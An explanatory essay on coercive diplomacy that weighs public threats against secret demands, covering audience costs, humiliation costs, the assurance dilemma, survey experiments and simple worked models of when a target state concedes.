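# Secret demands and quiet concessions: does secrecy help a coerced state back down?

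## The argument for making demands in secret

Coercion is one government's attempt to change another's conduct by threatening to hurt it, for example with sanctions, lost aid or attack. The government that makes the demand is the coercer, and the government that receives it is the target. The coercer can make its demand in public, where the target's citizens and other states can see it, or in secret, so that only a small circle in the two governments knows about it. Since the 1990s an influential line of theory has favoured public demands, because a leader who has made a threat in front of voters will find it embarrassing to retreat. The rival argument is that secrecy helps a threat succeed, because the target's leader can give way with less embarrassment when people at home don't know about the demand.

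### What a coercive demand contains

Most of the vocabulary comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling and his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. In its opening chapter, "The Diplomacy of Violence", Schelling wrote that coercion differs from brute force because it works through the victim's own choice. A strong enough army can seize a province without the cooperation of the people it drives out, but a coercer needs its target to cooperate, so it must threaten pain that the target can avoid by complying. The two sides' interests also cannot be wholly opposed. Compliance must hurt the target less than the punishment would, and the coercer must value it more than the pleasure of hurting an enemy.

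A coercive demand has three parts: the demand itself, a threat of what will follow refusal, and an assurance of what will follow compliance. In June 1945, for example, President Truman notified Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley in northern Italy. French troops had occupied the valley against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any effort to dislodge them as a hostile act. Truman demanded withdrawal, threatened to withhold supplies, and implied that they would resume once the troops left. The French depended completely on those supplies, and they complied.

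Coercers tend to neglect assurance, the promise not to punish the target or demand more once it complies. Without that promise, the target has no reason to give in. Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a coercer's threat more believable also make its promise of restraint less believable. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) traces the credibility of assurances to the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint. A target may well believe that a very strong state will strike if refused, but it may also suspect that the state will return with more demands if it complies.

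### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence uses a threat to keep a state from starting something. A threat can also be used to make a state change what it is already doing, and Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of his book, proposed calling this "compellence", for want of a better word. He explained the difference with cars. A driver who parks across a road has made a deterrent threat and can then sit still, since any collision is up to the other driver. A driver who wants to clear a parked car out of the road has to drive at it so fast that only the other driver can prevent the crash.

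A deterrent threat can stay in place forever, but a compellent one needs some kind of deadline, or the target can put off complying indefinitely. A compellent demand such as "go back" is also less clear than a deterrent one such as "stay where you are", because it leaves open how far back to go. Schelling put demands to stop an activity already under way close to compellence. How clear such a demand is depends on the activity. Everyone knows what it means to stop flying spy planes over a border, but "stop supporting the insurgents" could cover anything from shipping rifles to printing leaflets.

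Whether a threat counts as deterrence or compellence depends partly on where one thinks the status quo lies. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, gives the example of American threats to China in the 1950s, which Washington saw as deterring an attack on Taiwan and Beijing saw as an attempt to force China to accept its own division. Sechser settles such cases by asking whether the demand would change the material situation or preserve it.

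Schelling thought compellence was harder than deterrence because the coercer has to move first, and because doing what another state demands looks much more like submission than not doing what it forbids. Robert Art, whom Sechser quotes, added that compellence stirs "the passions of the target state" more directly, through the pain and humiliation it inflicts. Historically, compellence has succeeded only about 35 percent of the time, according to *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (Pauly and Weiss 2025).

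The case for secrecy starts from the point about visible submission. China never had to admit that American threats kept it off Taiwan, since it could always claim that it would take the island when it chose to. The Soviet Union had no such excuse when it removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962 after an American naval blockade, because nobody would have believed that it had been about to remove them anyway. Schelling's clearest example is the American base at Guantanamo, whose water Fidel Castro cut off. If the Americans had left because of that, the world would have seen them submit, whereas if an earthquake had dried up the supply, they could have judged the same base uneconomic and left without losing face.

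### Why public threats seem stronger

If being seen to give in is so damaging for the target, why would a coercer ever make its demands in public? The usual answer concerns credibility, meaning how likely the target thinks the coercer is to carry out the threat if refused. A leader who is bluffing can send the same message as one who is serious, so the target learns little from the message alone.

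The political scientist James Fearon gave the best-known solution in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which models a crisis as a war of attrition. At each moment, each leader can raise the stakes, give way or go to war. A leader who gives way suffers a penalty, the audience cost, which grows the longer the two sides have faced each other in public. For a coercer's leader, this is the domestic penalty for making a public threat and then not carrying it out. The audience cost is separate from the loss of whatever was in dispute. In Fearon's account, that loss is the same whether a leader concedes on the first day or after weeks of escalation.

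*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011) describes two ways audience costs help a coercer. First, they signal resolve. A leader who knows he will retreat has good reason to avoid a penalty for retreating, so leaders who expose themselves to one are more likely to be serious. Second, they can lock a leader in. After enough public threats, a leader who began with only a moderate interest in the dispute may find retreat so damaging that fighting becomes the better option. The target gives way if it sees this in time, but if both sides lock themselves in before either sees it, they can end up in a war over stakes that neither would have fought for at the start.

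Fearon expected democracies to signal their resolve more credibly, because voters can remove a leader who bluffs. Jessica Weeks replied in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that leaders of other regimes can also generate audience costs if domestic elites can coordinate against them and foreigners can see that possibility.

The mechanism has a drawback, which Fearon explained in *“Credibility” is not everything but it’s not nothing either* (2013), a post about Syria on the blog The Monkey Cage. Commentators were then telling President Obama never to draw a red line he would not enforce and never to use force merely for the sake of credibility. Fearon pointed out that these two rules conflict. If a leader will always decide on the merits of the moment, an adversary learns nothing from his earlier public statements. An adversary can learn from them only if going back on them would hurt the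 leader, and in that case the leader may one day use force that he would otherwise have avoided.

The size of audience costs is disputed. Snyder and Borghard searched the histories of post-1945 crises for leaders whom the public had punished simply for making an empty threat, and found hardly any. Leaders mostly avoid threats that commit them unambiguously. Voters care more about the policy than about whether a leader's actions match his words, and Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a public threat. Authoritarian targets also do not interpret democratic threats in the way the theory requires. Fearon replies that Snyder and Borghard asked the wrong question. Even if the public is glad that its leader stayed out of a war, the leader may wish he had never made the threat, and that regret is the audience cost. This is fair as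 a definition, but such regret is very hard for historians to observe. The doubt about audience costs strengthens the case for secret demands, because a coercer gives up little by staying quiet if going public adds little credibility.

Publicity creates a further difficulty that follows from Fearon's own model. Either leader can face a domestic penalty for backing down, and the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to do so. A public demand also exposes the target's leader to a humiliation cost, the domestic penalty he suffers when people at home see him give in to a foreign threat. Publicity makes the threat more believable by raising the coercer's audience cost, but it makes the demand harder to accept by raising the target's humiliation cost. Which effect is larger varies from case to case.

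### The case for secrecy, in four premises

The press had criticised President Johnson for bombing North Vietnam without saying exactly what he wanted from Hanoi. In 1966, Schelling suggested that vagueness, or an explicit demand made only in private, might be useful. If any European journalist could tell what Washington had demanded, any compliance by Hanoi would be fully public and perhaps embarrassing. Kurizaki (2007) later formalised this idea in *Efficient Secrecy*, using a model in which a private threat of limited credibility can compel as well as a fully credible public one.

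Stated in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Leaders pay at home when people see them give in to a foreign threat.
2. Keeping the demand secret removes most of that cost.
3. The target can still believe a threat that nobody else hears.
4. The concession, or at least the foreign pressure behind it, can stay hidden long enough to protect the leader who made it.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. Snyder and Borghard, perhaps without meaning to, give some support to one of them, the claim that leaders suffer for giving in. They hold that citizens care about national honour whether or not their own leader has issued a threat, and they quote Schelling's remark that someone who is publicly invited to play chicken and says he would rather not has just played. But some demands don't involve anything the public cares about, and giving in to those causes no humiliation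 that secrecy could prevent.

Whether secrecy removes the cost of backing down depends on who would punish the leader. Voters and newspapers may never learn of a secret demand. But if a dozen generals and party chiefs can bring the leader down, as Weeks's work suggests they sometimes can, several of them probably have to know about it. Secrecy can also remove pressure for a concession, because people outside the government cannot respond to a threat they don't know about. Schelling warned that coercing a government differs from coercing a person because those who feel the threat most keenly may hold no office and have to put pressure on those who do.

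Scholars disagree about whether the target will believe a secret threat. In *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, Yarhi-Milo observes that rationalist theories treat private diplomatic messages as "cheap talk", words that carry no penalty for bluffing, but argues that private reassurances can still be credible. Eric Min draws on more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963 to argue that private statements gain credibility from being rare, precise and addressed to one listener.

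Whether a leader can hide a concession depends largely on what it physically involves. A government can let its support for an insurgency dwindle without saying so, but a blockading fleet would see it shipping missiles home. When people are bound to notice the change, the leader needs a cover story that publicly explains the concession without mentioning the foreign demand, as the earthquake at Guantanamo would have done.

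A little arithmetic shows how the premises work together. Schelling's condition for successful compellence is that the threatened harm must outweigh both the thing demanded and the loss of prestige in yielding it. Let D be the damage the coercer threatens, p the chance the target gives of suffering it after refusing, and q the chance it gives of suffering it even after complying. Let V be the value of what the target would give up and H the humiliation cost. The target does better by complying when

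(p − q) × D > V + H.

The threat affects p and the assurance affects q. A coercer that makes its demand in secret is betting that H will fall by more than the left-hand side does. Suppose D is 100, V is 40 and q is 0.1. If the demand is public, with p at 0.9 and H at 50, the left-hand side is 80 and the right-hand side is 90, so the target refuses. If secrecy lowers p to 0.7 and H to 10, the two sides become 60 and 50, and the target complies.

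In this example, secrecy helps only if every premise holds. If the target thinks the private message is probably a bluff and p drops to 0.5, the left side is only 40, and the target refuses. It also refuses if insiders would punish the leader anyway and H falls only to 35. If the leader expects the story to leak, H goes back to 50, and the target refuses by a wider margin than under the public threat. And if humiliation was never worth more than 15, the public demand would have succeeded without secrecy, 80 against 55. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why evidence for one premise does little for the argument unless the others also hold.

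The premises do not cover q, but secrecy may well affect it. A coercer can break a promise of restraint without any public noticing if only a few officials have heard it. On the other hand, a coercer that has not roused its own citizens may find it easier to stop once it has what it asked for.

### What exactly is secret

"Secret diplomacy" can refer to several things that governments can hide separately: the demand, the threat, the concession, and anything the coercer gives in return. In the Cuban missile crisis, some of these were public and others secret. President Kennedy made the demand on television on October 22, 1962, and the naval blockade was public. According to Sechser, the most explicit threat came in private, when Attorney General Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The Soviet concession was public. The United States removed its own missiles from Turkey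 after the crisis, but in 1966 Schelling could report only a widespread suspicion that this had been part of a bargain.

Which leader secrecy protects depends on what is hidden. If the demand is public, keeping the threat private does little for the target's leader, because citizens who know what the foreigners wanted will recognise compliance. Hiding the demand protects him more, provided the concession is invisible or has a plausible cover story. Hiding a return favour mainly protects the coercer's leader, who can claim to have given nothing in return. It may even hurt the target's leader, who could have used the favour to show his public that he had won something.

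Some coercers want the target to be seen backing down. Schelling thought that Kennedy "undoubtedly wanted some conspicuous compliance" in 1962, to show Moscow the risks of testing the United States. A quiet concession gives such a coercer less than it wants, even if the target could make it easily.

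## What giving in costs a leader, and which costs secrecy removes

Giving in can harm a leader in several ways, most of which don't depend on whether anyone outside the two governments is watching. He loses whatever the coercer demanded, and the coercer learns that he yields under pressure. The coercer may also punish him anyway or make a new demand. If others find out that he gave in, he may be humiliated at home, and other states may decide that he is weak and try threats of their own. The case for secret demands treats humiliation as the main thing that stops a leader from giving in.

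Secrecy can reduce a cost only if the cost depends on somebody who can be kept from finding out.

| Cost of giving in | Who has to know for the cost to arise | What secrecy does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the thing demanded | Nobody | Nothing |
| Humiliation at home | Citizens, or insiders who can punish the leader | Removes the citizens' part and leaves the insiders' part |
| A name for weakness among other states | Foreign governments | Reduces it for as long as the concession stays hidden |
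| The coercer's lesson that the target yields | The coercer | Nothing |
| Later punishment or new demands | The coercer | Could raise or lower it |

Conceding can harm the target more than it first appears to, because some concessions leave it weaker in the next dispute. Pauly gives the example of Czechoslovakia, which lost the fortifications along its border when it handed the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938. Keeping the deal secret would not have made the country any less exposed.

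Leaders often talk as though avoiding a reputation for weakness were worth a war. *Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang 2019) quotes Margaret Thatcher on the Falkland Islands, weighing the cost of fighting Argentina against the cost Britain "would one day have to pay" if it let the invasion stand. The invasion was public, so other states would have noticed if she had let it stand. A government that receives a private demand may be able to comply without other states finding out, which would give them no new reason to think it would yield to them too. Foreign intelligence services may still notice a change in conduct that the public misses, so secrecy protects a leader less well from other governments than from voters at home.

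### Why weak states refuse strong ones

American threats have succeeded between 18 and 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts, according to figures Pauly collects. That is a poor record for the state best able to carry out its threats. Sechser offered an explanation in 2010, called "Goliath's curse". A strong coercer can fight with little loss, so an easy win may tempt it to make another demand. The weak target therefore has a reason to make the first win difficult. Even a government that fully believes the threat may, in Sechser's words, "fight losing wars to deter future aggression".

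In a 2016 study of actual disputes, Sechser found that targets resisted more often when the coercer was close by, had attacked them before, or could project power over long distances. All three make further demands more likely. Some also make the threat more believable, which should have made targets give in more often.

Secrecy doesn't help when the target is trying to look tough to the coercer, because the coercer knows about its own demand. It learns as much about the target's toughness from a private response as from a public one, whether the target refuses or gives in.

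Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, accept most of this but think the target's reasoning is simpler. In their account, the target no longer tries to teach the coercer anything. It expects intolerable demands whatever it does, so it would gain nothing by conceding and may as well keep what it has.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the target is protecting its reputation, the coercer can compensate it with a side payment, as Sechser recommends. A secret payment would be easier to arrange because the coercer's own voters would not see it. But Pauly objects that a payment does nothing to ease the target's suspicion that the coercer will make more demands later. If that suspicion is the real obstacle, the target needs a credible promise that the coercer won't.

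### The assurance dilemma

States that can make the most credible threats have the most trouble making that promise credible. Cebul and colleagues tested this in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents played policy advisers in an imaginary crisis set in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The Chinese leader said he looked forward to peaceful relations, but threatened "active measures" if Washington refused.

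The researchers randomly varied two details in what respondents read. One was whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region. The other was whether China had kept to an earlier agreement with Vietnam over the Paracel Islands or had gone on to press Vietnam for more.

On a five-point scale, Chinese superiority raised respondents' belief in China's threat by about 0.4 points and lowered their belief in its promise of restraint by about 0.2. A record of restraint raised belief in the promise by about a third of a point, had no measurable effect on belief in the threat, and made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist the demand.

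The results support a mild form of the assurance dilemma. Extra power made China's promise less credible, but it increased the credibility of China's threat by about twice as much, and respondents facing a stronger China were more willing to give in overall. The researchers suggest that more power could have the opposite effect for a coercer whose threats everybody already believes, since it would add little to the threat's credibility while still making the promise less credible.

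Pauly explains why a target may fear punishment even from a coercer that means what it says. A coercer often has several complaints but only one punishment, so a target that settles one complaint may still be punished for the others. Schelling noticed this with his own children, who defied him if they saw that he was "mad already". Saddam Hussein reasoned the same way in the 1990s, when he told his advisers that Iraq could have UN sanctions with inspectors or without them.

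A coercer can also lose control of its own side. In 1757 a British garrison surrendered Fort William Henry to the French on agreed terms. France's Native allies had not accepted those terms and felt cheated of their plunder, so they attacked the retreating columns.

Finally, a concession can reveal secrets. A government that admits to a hidden programme may disclose more than the coercer knew, and the coercer may then decide that it asked for too little.

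### What a secret promise is worth

A secret promise of restraint is weaker than a public one, partly because a leader can break it without being punished at home. Cebul and colleagues describe a model by Kydd and McManus in which public assurances help to settle crises because a leader who breaks one incurs an audience cost. They also cite evidence from Levy and co-authors that leaders do lose support at home when they promise to stay out of a conflict and then enter it. As with threats, how much this matters depends on how large audience costs are.

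Reputation is a second difficulty. Cheating would damage a state's reputation for restraint, which gives a target some reason to trust it. In the survey experiment, respondents trusted China more because they knew how it had treated Vietnam. If China had made and kept its agreement with Vietnam in secret, its restraint would have improved its reputation only with Vietnam, and breaking the agreement would have done little harm to its reputation elsewhere.

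A cheated target could try to hold the coercer to its word by exposing the deal, but its leader would then have to tell his own public that he had given in to a foreign threat and got nothing for it. The coercer knows this, so the threat of exposure does little to deter it from cheating.

A private promise also does not bind anyone who took no part in it. In 2017 Congress restricted the president's ability to lift US sanctions imposed on Russia over interference in the 2016 election. A president who had privately promised to lift them would have needed the cooperation of Congress, which had promised nothing. Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis both observed that a target often learns most about a coercer's intentions by overhearing what the coercer's leader tells an audience that matters to him. If the coercer's officials speak only in private talks, the target has little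 to overhear.

But secrecy can also make a promise more believable. Keeping talks from people who would wreck an agreement gives them less chance to do so, and Pauly notes that they find it easier to prevent a bargain than to undo one. Private talks also let the coercer show the target what its spies have already found, so the target can concede without confessing anything new. American and British officials shared such intelligence with Libya in the talks that led to its 2003 nuclear deal.

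Secrecy may also remove one motive for needless punishment. When Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes even after the crew's release, as a lesson to others. A coercer has much less reason to make an example of a state if nobody else knows about the dispute.

On this evidence, a secret promise seems harder to sabotage before the deal is done than a public one, but easier to go back on years later. Whether or not the promise is public, the target can check fairly soon whether the coercer has lifted a sanction or called off an attack. It cannot check whether the coercer's next government will honour a promise that few people heard. Secret promises therefore suit demands that the target can satisfy once and for a quick return. They suit a lasting sacrifice of military strength much less well, because the target would have to rely on the promise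 for as long as it stayed weak.

### Whether coercion makes a public more willing to fight

Secrecy is supposed to remove the humiliation of giving in, so the argument needs evidence that citizens resent giving in to foreigners. A threat could instead make citizens more willing to compromise if they weighed only gains and losses, because it increases what they stand to lose by resisting.

Dafoe and colleagues tested this in February 2016 with 1,761 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All the respondents read about a tense dispute with China over American military operations in the East China Sea. One group read only this, while another also read that China had deliberately shot down an American plane and killed the pilot. In the second group, 64 percent were willing to use military force to back the American position, compared with 40 percent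 in the first. The second group was also more willing to accept at least a low risk of war (58 percent versus 42 percent) and some military deaths (38 percent versus 27 percent).

People might react this way because the attack taught them something about China's intentions. So the researchers gave two other groups a story in which a Chinese plane flew dangerously close to an American one several times. In one version the planes narrowly missed each other, and in the other they collided on the third pass and the American pilot died. China behaved the same way in both versions, and only luck differed. Yet 58 percent supported force after the collision, compared with 46 percent after the near miss. Tolerance for economic losses also rose, but the increases in tolerance for military deaths and for the risk of war were too small to rule out chance.

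A final group read about an American pilot who died when his plane crashed in a storm during a routine exercise. His death did not make respondents any more willing to fight, even though he was serving the same policy. They became more willing only when a rival had caused the death. Respondents who read about the attack or the collision also gave more weight to punishing China and honouring the dead pilot.

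The experiment is good evidence that coercion can harden public opinion, but it only partly tests the premise about humiliation. The researchers varied the harm that China did, but not whether China made a demand or whether the American public knew about it. Respondents were asked how far the United States should go, but not whether they would punish a president who gave way.

For purely verbal threats, Dafoe and colleagues rely on historical examples. In 1797 French agents privately demanded bribes from American diplomats before they would open negotiations. After President Adams released the diplomats' reports in 1798, Americans took up the slogan "Millions for defense but not one cent for tribute". In 1870 Bismarck edited an account of a conversation between the Prussian king and the French ambassador to make it sound insulting, and the French declared war.

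Both exchanges began in private, and the public fury came only after they were published. The researchers conclude from cases like these that an act provokes more anger when it is explicit, public and insulting. They suggest this is why governments often make demands in private first, and seldom spell them out when they do go public. But a secret demand can still become public and provoke great anger, as happened in both cases within months.

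*Provocation, Bargaining, and War* (Cho, Haynes and Yoder 2024) has since added this reaction to a formal model of bargaining, in which the coercer's signals raise the target's resolve. A coercer that makes a public statement or moves troops to look serious may therefore face a more stubborn opponent.

### What a leader can say when he backs down

An angry public is a problem for a leader only if it would hold a concession against him. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) used a 2015 survey experiment in China to compare several ways a Chinese leader might retreat in a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Approval rose above the baseline level of support for a concession when the leader promised economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's identity as a peaceful nation, cited the harm conflict would do to China's development, or accepted United Nations mediation. It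 fell below the baseline only when the leader backed down in the face of American military threats. Nationalists and hawks reacted especially badly.

This is close to a direct test of what secrecy offers the target's leader. If Washington threatens Beijing in private and Beijing complies, the Chinese leader can tell his public that he acted for the sake of peace or economic growth. Quek and Johnston found that people respond well to both explanations. If Washington makes the same threat in public, complying becomes the one kind of retreat that people punished.

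The real difference is probably smaller than the survey's, because respondents who read the peaceful explanation had no reason to suspect American pressure behind it, whereas real citizens might hear rumours. A drop in approval in a survey also does not necessarily threaten a leader's hold on power.

A Japanese experiment gave a different result. Nguyen Cao (2025), in *To war or not to war*, surveyed 1,905 eligible voters in December 2021. All of them read a scenario in which China occupied one of the Senkaku Islands and their own government took a tough line, then backed down. Compared with respondents who were given no reason for the reversal, approval of the government was 15 percentage points higher when it cited the threat of war with China, and 17 points higher when it cited the casualties that retaking the island would cause. Approval was highest when the government turned to the United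 Nations or an international court. The threat of Chinese economic sanctions was the only reason that did not raise approval.

Japan's strong anti-war sentiment, which Nguyen Cao stresses, is surely part of why a foreign threat of war would hurt a Chinese leader and help a Japanese one. The difference between the scenarios also matters. In the Japanese one, China had already taken the island and wasn't ordering Japan to do anything. Every respondent knew about the loss, so any humiliation it caused already affected approval in the group that heard no explanation. An explanation could then only raise approval, though the average remained slightly negative even when the government cited war or casualties.

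The Japanese result complicates the case for secrecy. If citizens fear war more than they mind submission, a leader who is threatened publicly can tell them he gave way to save lives, and they will partly forgive him. If the threat was secret, he cannot use that excuse without revealing the threat. So a coercer needs to know how the target's public weighs war against submission before it decides that secrecy will help the leader. The excuse may also depend on the type of threat, since citing economic sanctions did not help the Japanese government. That gives a coercer reason to be more careful about publicity when it threatens tariffs than when it threatens war, though this is only one result from one country.

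Mediation helped leaders in both countries, and it doesn't require secrecy. A leader can say he agreed to a United Nations proposal even if everyone knows which state made the threats. Outside an experiment, it is hard to separate mediation from other influences. In April 2026, the US president threatened Iran in a public post, warning that "a whole civilization" would die that night, then agreed to a two-week pause 90 minutes before his deadline. Pakistan had mediated, and Iran had offered a ten-point proposal. The White House credited the threat. *Trust Cannot Be Threatened into Existence* (2026), an opinion article for the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, credited Pakistan's mediation, economic pain, the military situation and a way for both sides to save face. All of these factors were present at once, so the episode cannot show which mattered.

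### Losing face in front of one person

Psychologists have studied in laboratories how it feels to give in, which surveys of the public measure less well. In *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face*, Johnson (1971) had 20 male students each play a board game against an opponent who was secretly working for the experimenter. Each player moved towards one of several goals and earned money for the points he won. The best goal was worth 3,000 points and the next best 1,000. After the student's first move towards the best goal, the opponent sent him a note threatening to fine him 3,000 points if he went there. A student who reached that goal and was fined would at best break even, so he had a financial reason to choose another.

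Johnson called this a deterrent threat. But he counted only students who had already set off towards the best goal, so in Schelling's terms the threat was at least close to compellence.

An assistant called out every move and plotted it on a large wall map. The assistant was a man for half the students and an attractive woman for the other half, because earlier research had found that male students worried more about how they looked in front of a woman. With the man watching, nine of the ten students complied at once and the tenth complied later. With the woman watching, two complied at once, four complied later and four never did. The students watched by the woman also rated avoiding the fine as less important.

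Johnson also describes an experiment by Brown (1968) in which a stooge exploited the participants, and an audience then told some of them they had looked foolish and weak. These participants retaliated more often and more severely than those the audience had praised, even though retaliating meant giving up gains.

Johnson concluded that threats are best delivered in private. Announcing a threat publicly may make it more credible, he wrote, but putting someone on the spot in public is self-defeating if the aim is to influence him. This is the basic argument for secret demands, made more than two decades before Fearon's article on audience costs. The evidence for it is thin, because each group had only ten students and Johnson did not compare a private threat with a public one. Someone watched every student in both groups, and the groups differed only in who was watching.

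That detail is a problem for his advice. One observer was enough to make most of the students refuse a sensible offer at first, if they cared what the observer thought. A secret demand to a government always has such observers, including the foreign minister who delivers it, the generals who must carry out the concession, and the coercer's own envoy. If leaders mind looking weak in front of people they know, they will still mind when the demand is kept out of the newspapers.

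Some of a leader's resistance to a demand may not depend on anyone else knowing about it. Psychologists call it "reactance" when people resist what they see as an attempt to take away their freedom to choose. Earlier findings on it were inconsistent, so *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. Health advice is also not much like an ultimatum. But if leaders do react this way, a secret demand will annoy them about as much as a public one, because they feel the threat to their freedom whether or not anyone else knows about it.

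Privacy may still help a proud leader control himself, because an insult is easier to ignore if the country hasn't heard it. Dafoe and colleagues note that people with a fierce sense of honour often ignore an insult when taking offence would be especially unwise. A biographer of President Andrew Jackson wrote that Jackson knew when to get angry and when not to.

### Whether autocrats find it easier to give in

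A dictator can keep a foreign demand out of the news more easily than a prime minister who faces a free press and a parliamentary opposition, and so should be better placed to concede quietly. Yet according to the Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, the Chinese government frequently stresses that popular nationalism limits its room for diplomatic compromise, even though the Communist Party has extensive means of controlling public opinion.

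Beijing would have a reason to make this claim even if it were untrue, because a government that seems unable to retreat may get better terms. Foreign specialists take the claim somewhat seriously. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed 799 international affairs experts in nine places, including Japan, Taiwan, India and the United States. He first described a crisis that the governments were handling in private, and American experts were the most confident that China would back down. When he then added Chinese public opinion to the scenario, American, British and Australian experts were more likely than the others to raise their estimate of China's resolve.

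However, Chubb also found that Chinese publicity was more likely to push experts towards approving a military response and standing firm than towards caution and compromise. His survey measures outsiders' beliefs about Beijing. Those beliefs may be wrong, but they still affect what a coercer does. If American officials share the American experts' view, they will expect China to resist a quiet demand less than a public one.

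Some survey evidence from China also casts doubt on the idea that nationalism traps Chinese leaders. Quek and Johnston found several explanations that made a retreat more popular, and a government that controls the news is well placed to make sure citizens hear one of them. They also think Chinese leaders may want more flexibility in a crisis, which would give Beijing a reason to use these explanations.

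But control of the news helps only a leader who has not already used it to stir up anger. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) draws on evidence from China, using two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment, which is a comparison based on a real event. It argues that leaders who bring up foreign provocations, even exaggerated or hypothetical ones, face more public disapproval if they then fail to act tough. An autocrat can decide whether his citizens hear about a foreign insult, but if he publicises it to rally support, he makes any later concession on the same subject more unpopular. A coercer therefore gains little by making its demand quietly if the target's leader has spent years giving speeches about foreign bullying over that issue.

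Censorship also does not hide a concession from the generals and party chiefs who, as Weeks argued, can sometimes bring an autocrat down. They may judge the concession more kindly than the public would, since they have seen the threat and know what could happen if the leader refused. Or one of them may be looking for a reason to replace the leader, and proof that he gave in to foreigners would provide one.

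These experiments can't show which reaction is more common, because none of them surveyed people in that position. The nearest substitute comes from Cebul and colleagues, who separately analyzed the respondents most like a typical policy-making elite and found much the same results as in the full sample. But they were testing whether Americans believed a promise from China, not whether a Chinese general would forgive a leader for yielding to an American threat. An autocrat who misjudges his generals may face much worse consequences than losing an election.

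## A model of public and secret threats

Kurizaki's 2007 argument for private threats uses a crisis game in which both the coercer's leader and the target's leader have a domestic audience. Making a threat public therefore makes backing down more damaging for both of them.

### Who moves and what each side knows

Games of this kind usually have three steps, as in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, a later paper that Kurizaki co-wrote:

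1. The coercer decides whether to challenge the target. If it doesn't, the status quo continues.
2. The target concedes or resists. If it concedes, the coercer gets what it demanded and the crisis ends.
3. If the target resists, the coercer either fights or backs down.

The coercer's leader incurs an audience cost if he backs down at step 3, and the target's leader incurs a humiliation cost if he concedes at step 2. Both leaders largely avoid these costs when the challenge is private.

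Each government knows how much it cares about the dispute but has to guess how much the other does. The target must choose at step 2 without knowing what the coercer will do at step 3. Its best clue is the challenge itself, but how much that reveals depends on the coercer's audience cost. If the cost is fairly low, determined coercers and bluffers are equally likely to make a challenge, so the target learns nothing from it. At higher costs some bluffers don't make a challenge, and at still higher costs none do.

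Kurizaki accepted that a target learns less from a private threat than from a public one, which he called secrecy's "informational inefficacy". But a less credible private threat can still compel just as well, because conceding to it does the target's leader less political harm at home. The target can concede without being sure that the coercer is serious, as long as it thinks that keeping what is demanded isn't worth the remaining risk. His historical illustration is the Alaska boundary dispute.

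### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate how this can happen. Suppose that the target trusts the coercer's assurance completely, so it fears punishment only if it refuses. The earlier condition for conceding then shortens to

p × W > v + h.

As before, p is the credibility of the threat, v is the value of what the target would give up, h is the humiliation cost, and W is the damage threatened. Suppose also that secrecy reduces h to zero.

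Let W be 100, v be 30 and h be 40. The target loses 70 if it concedes in public, so it yields only if p is above 0.70. It loses 30 if it concedes in secret, so it yields if p is above 0.30. A public threat with a credibility of 0.9 therefore works, and so does a secret one with a credibility of 0.5. In both cases the target is better off by 20 if it concedes, because its expected loss from resisting is 90 under the public threat and 50 under the secret one.

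Changing the humiliation cost or the credibility of the secret threat changes the result:

| Humiliation cost in public | Credibility, public and secret | Public demand | Secret demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 90 against 70: concedes | 50 against 30: concedes |
| 65 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 90 against 95: refuses | 50 against 30: concedes |
| 5 | 0.9 and 0.25 | 90 against 35: concedes | 25 against 30: refuses |

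In general, secrecy gives the target more reason to concede when the humiliation it prevents is greater than the expected loss it takes out of the threat:

h > (public p − secret p) × W.

When h is 40, the two sides of this condition are equal, so secrecy makes no difference. When h is 65, secrecy helps, because the coercer still loses only 40 points from the fall in credibility. When h is 5 and secret credibility is 0.25, secrecy prevents 5 points of humiliation but removes 65 points of the threat's expected loss, which leaves the coercer much worse off.

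A stronger reason to concede doesn't always change what the target does. If credibility stays at 0.9 in public and 0.5 in secret, and h stays at 40, the outcome depends on W, the damage the coercer can threaten. When W is below 60, the target refuses both kinds of demand. When W is above about 78, it accepts both. Secrecy changes the outcome only between those figures, where the threat is large enough to outweigh the thing demanded but too small to outweigh the humiliation as well. A coercer that can threaten overwhelming damage therefore needs secrecy less, at least if the target isn't worried about what the coercer will demand next.

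The range in which only a secret demand works exists whenever the secret threat keeps more than v/(v + h) of the public threat's credibility. With v at 30 and h at 40, that fraction is 43 percent, but it would fall to 11 percent if the thing demanded were worth only 5. Secrecy is therefore most useful when the target places little value on what is demanded but would find it very embarrassing to concede, and least useful when the target resists because it badly wants to keep what it has.

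Secrecy has less of an advantage if insiders would punish the leader anyway, or if the threat might leak. If insiders impose 15 of the original 40 points of humiliation, a secret threat needs a credibility above 0.45 to succeed, so 0.5 is still enough. If they impose 25, it needs a credibility above 0.55, so 0.5 is no longer enough.

### What secrecy does to the coercer

If a coercer threatens in secret and the target refuses, the coercer's leader can still decide whether punishment is worthwhile. If it isn't, he can drop the matter without his own voters noticing. This lowers the risk of a war over a dispute neither side cares much about, but it also makes bluffing more attractive.

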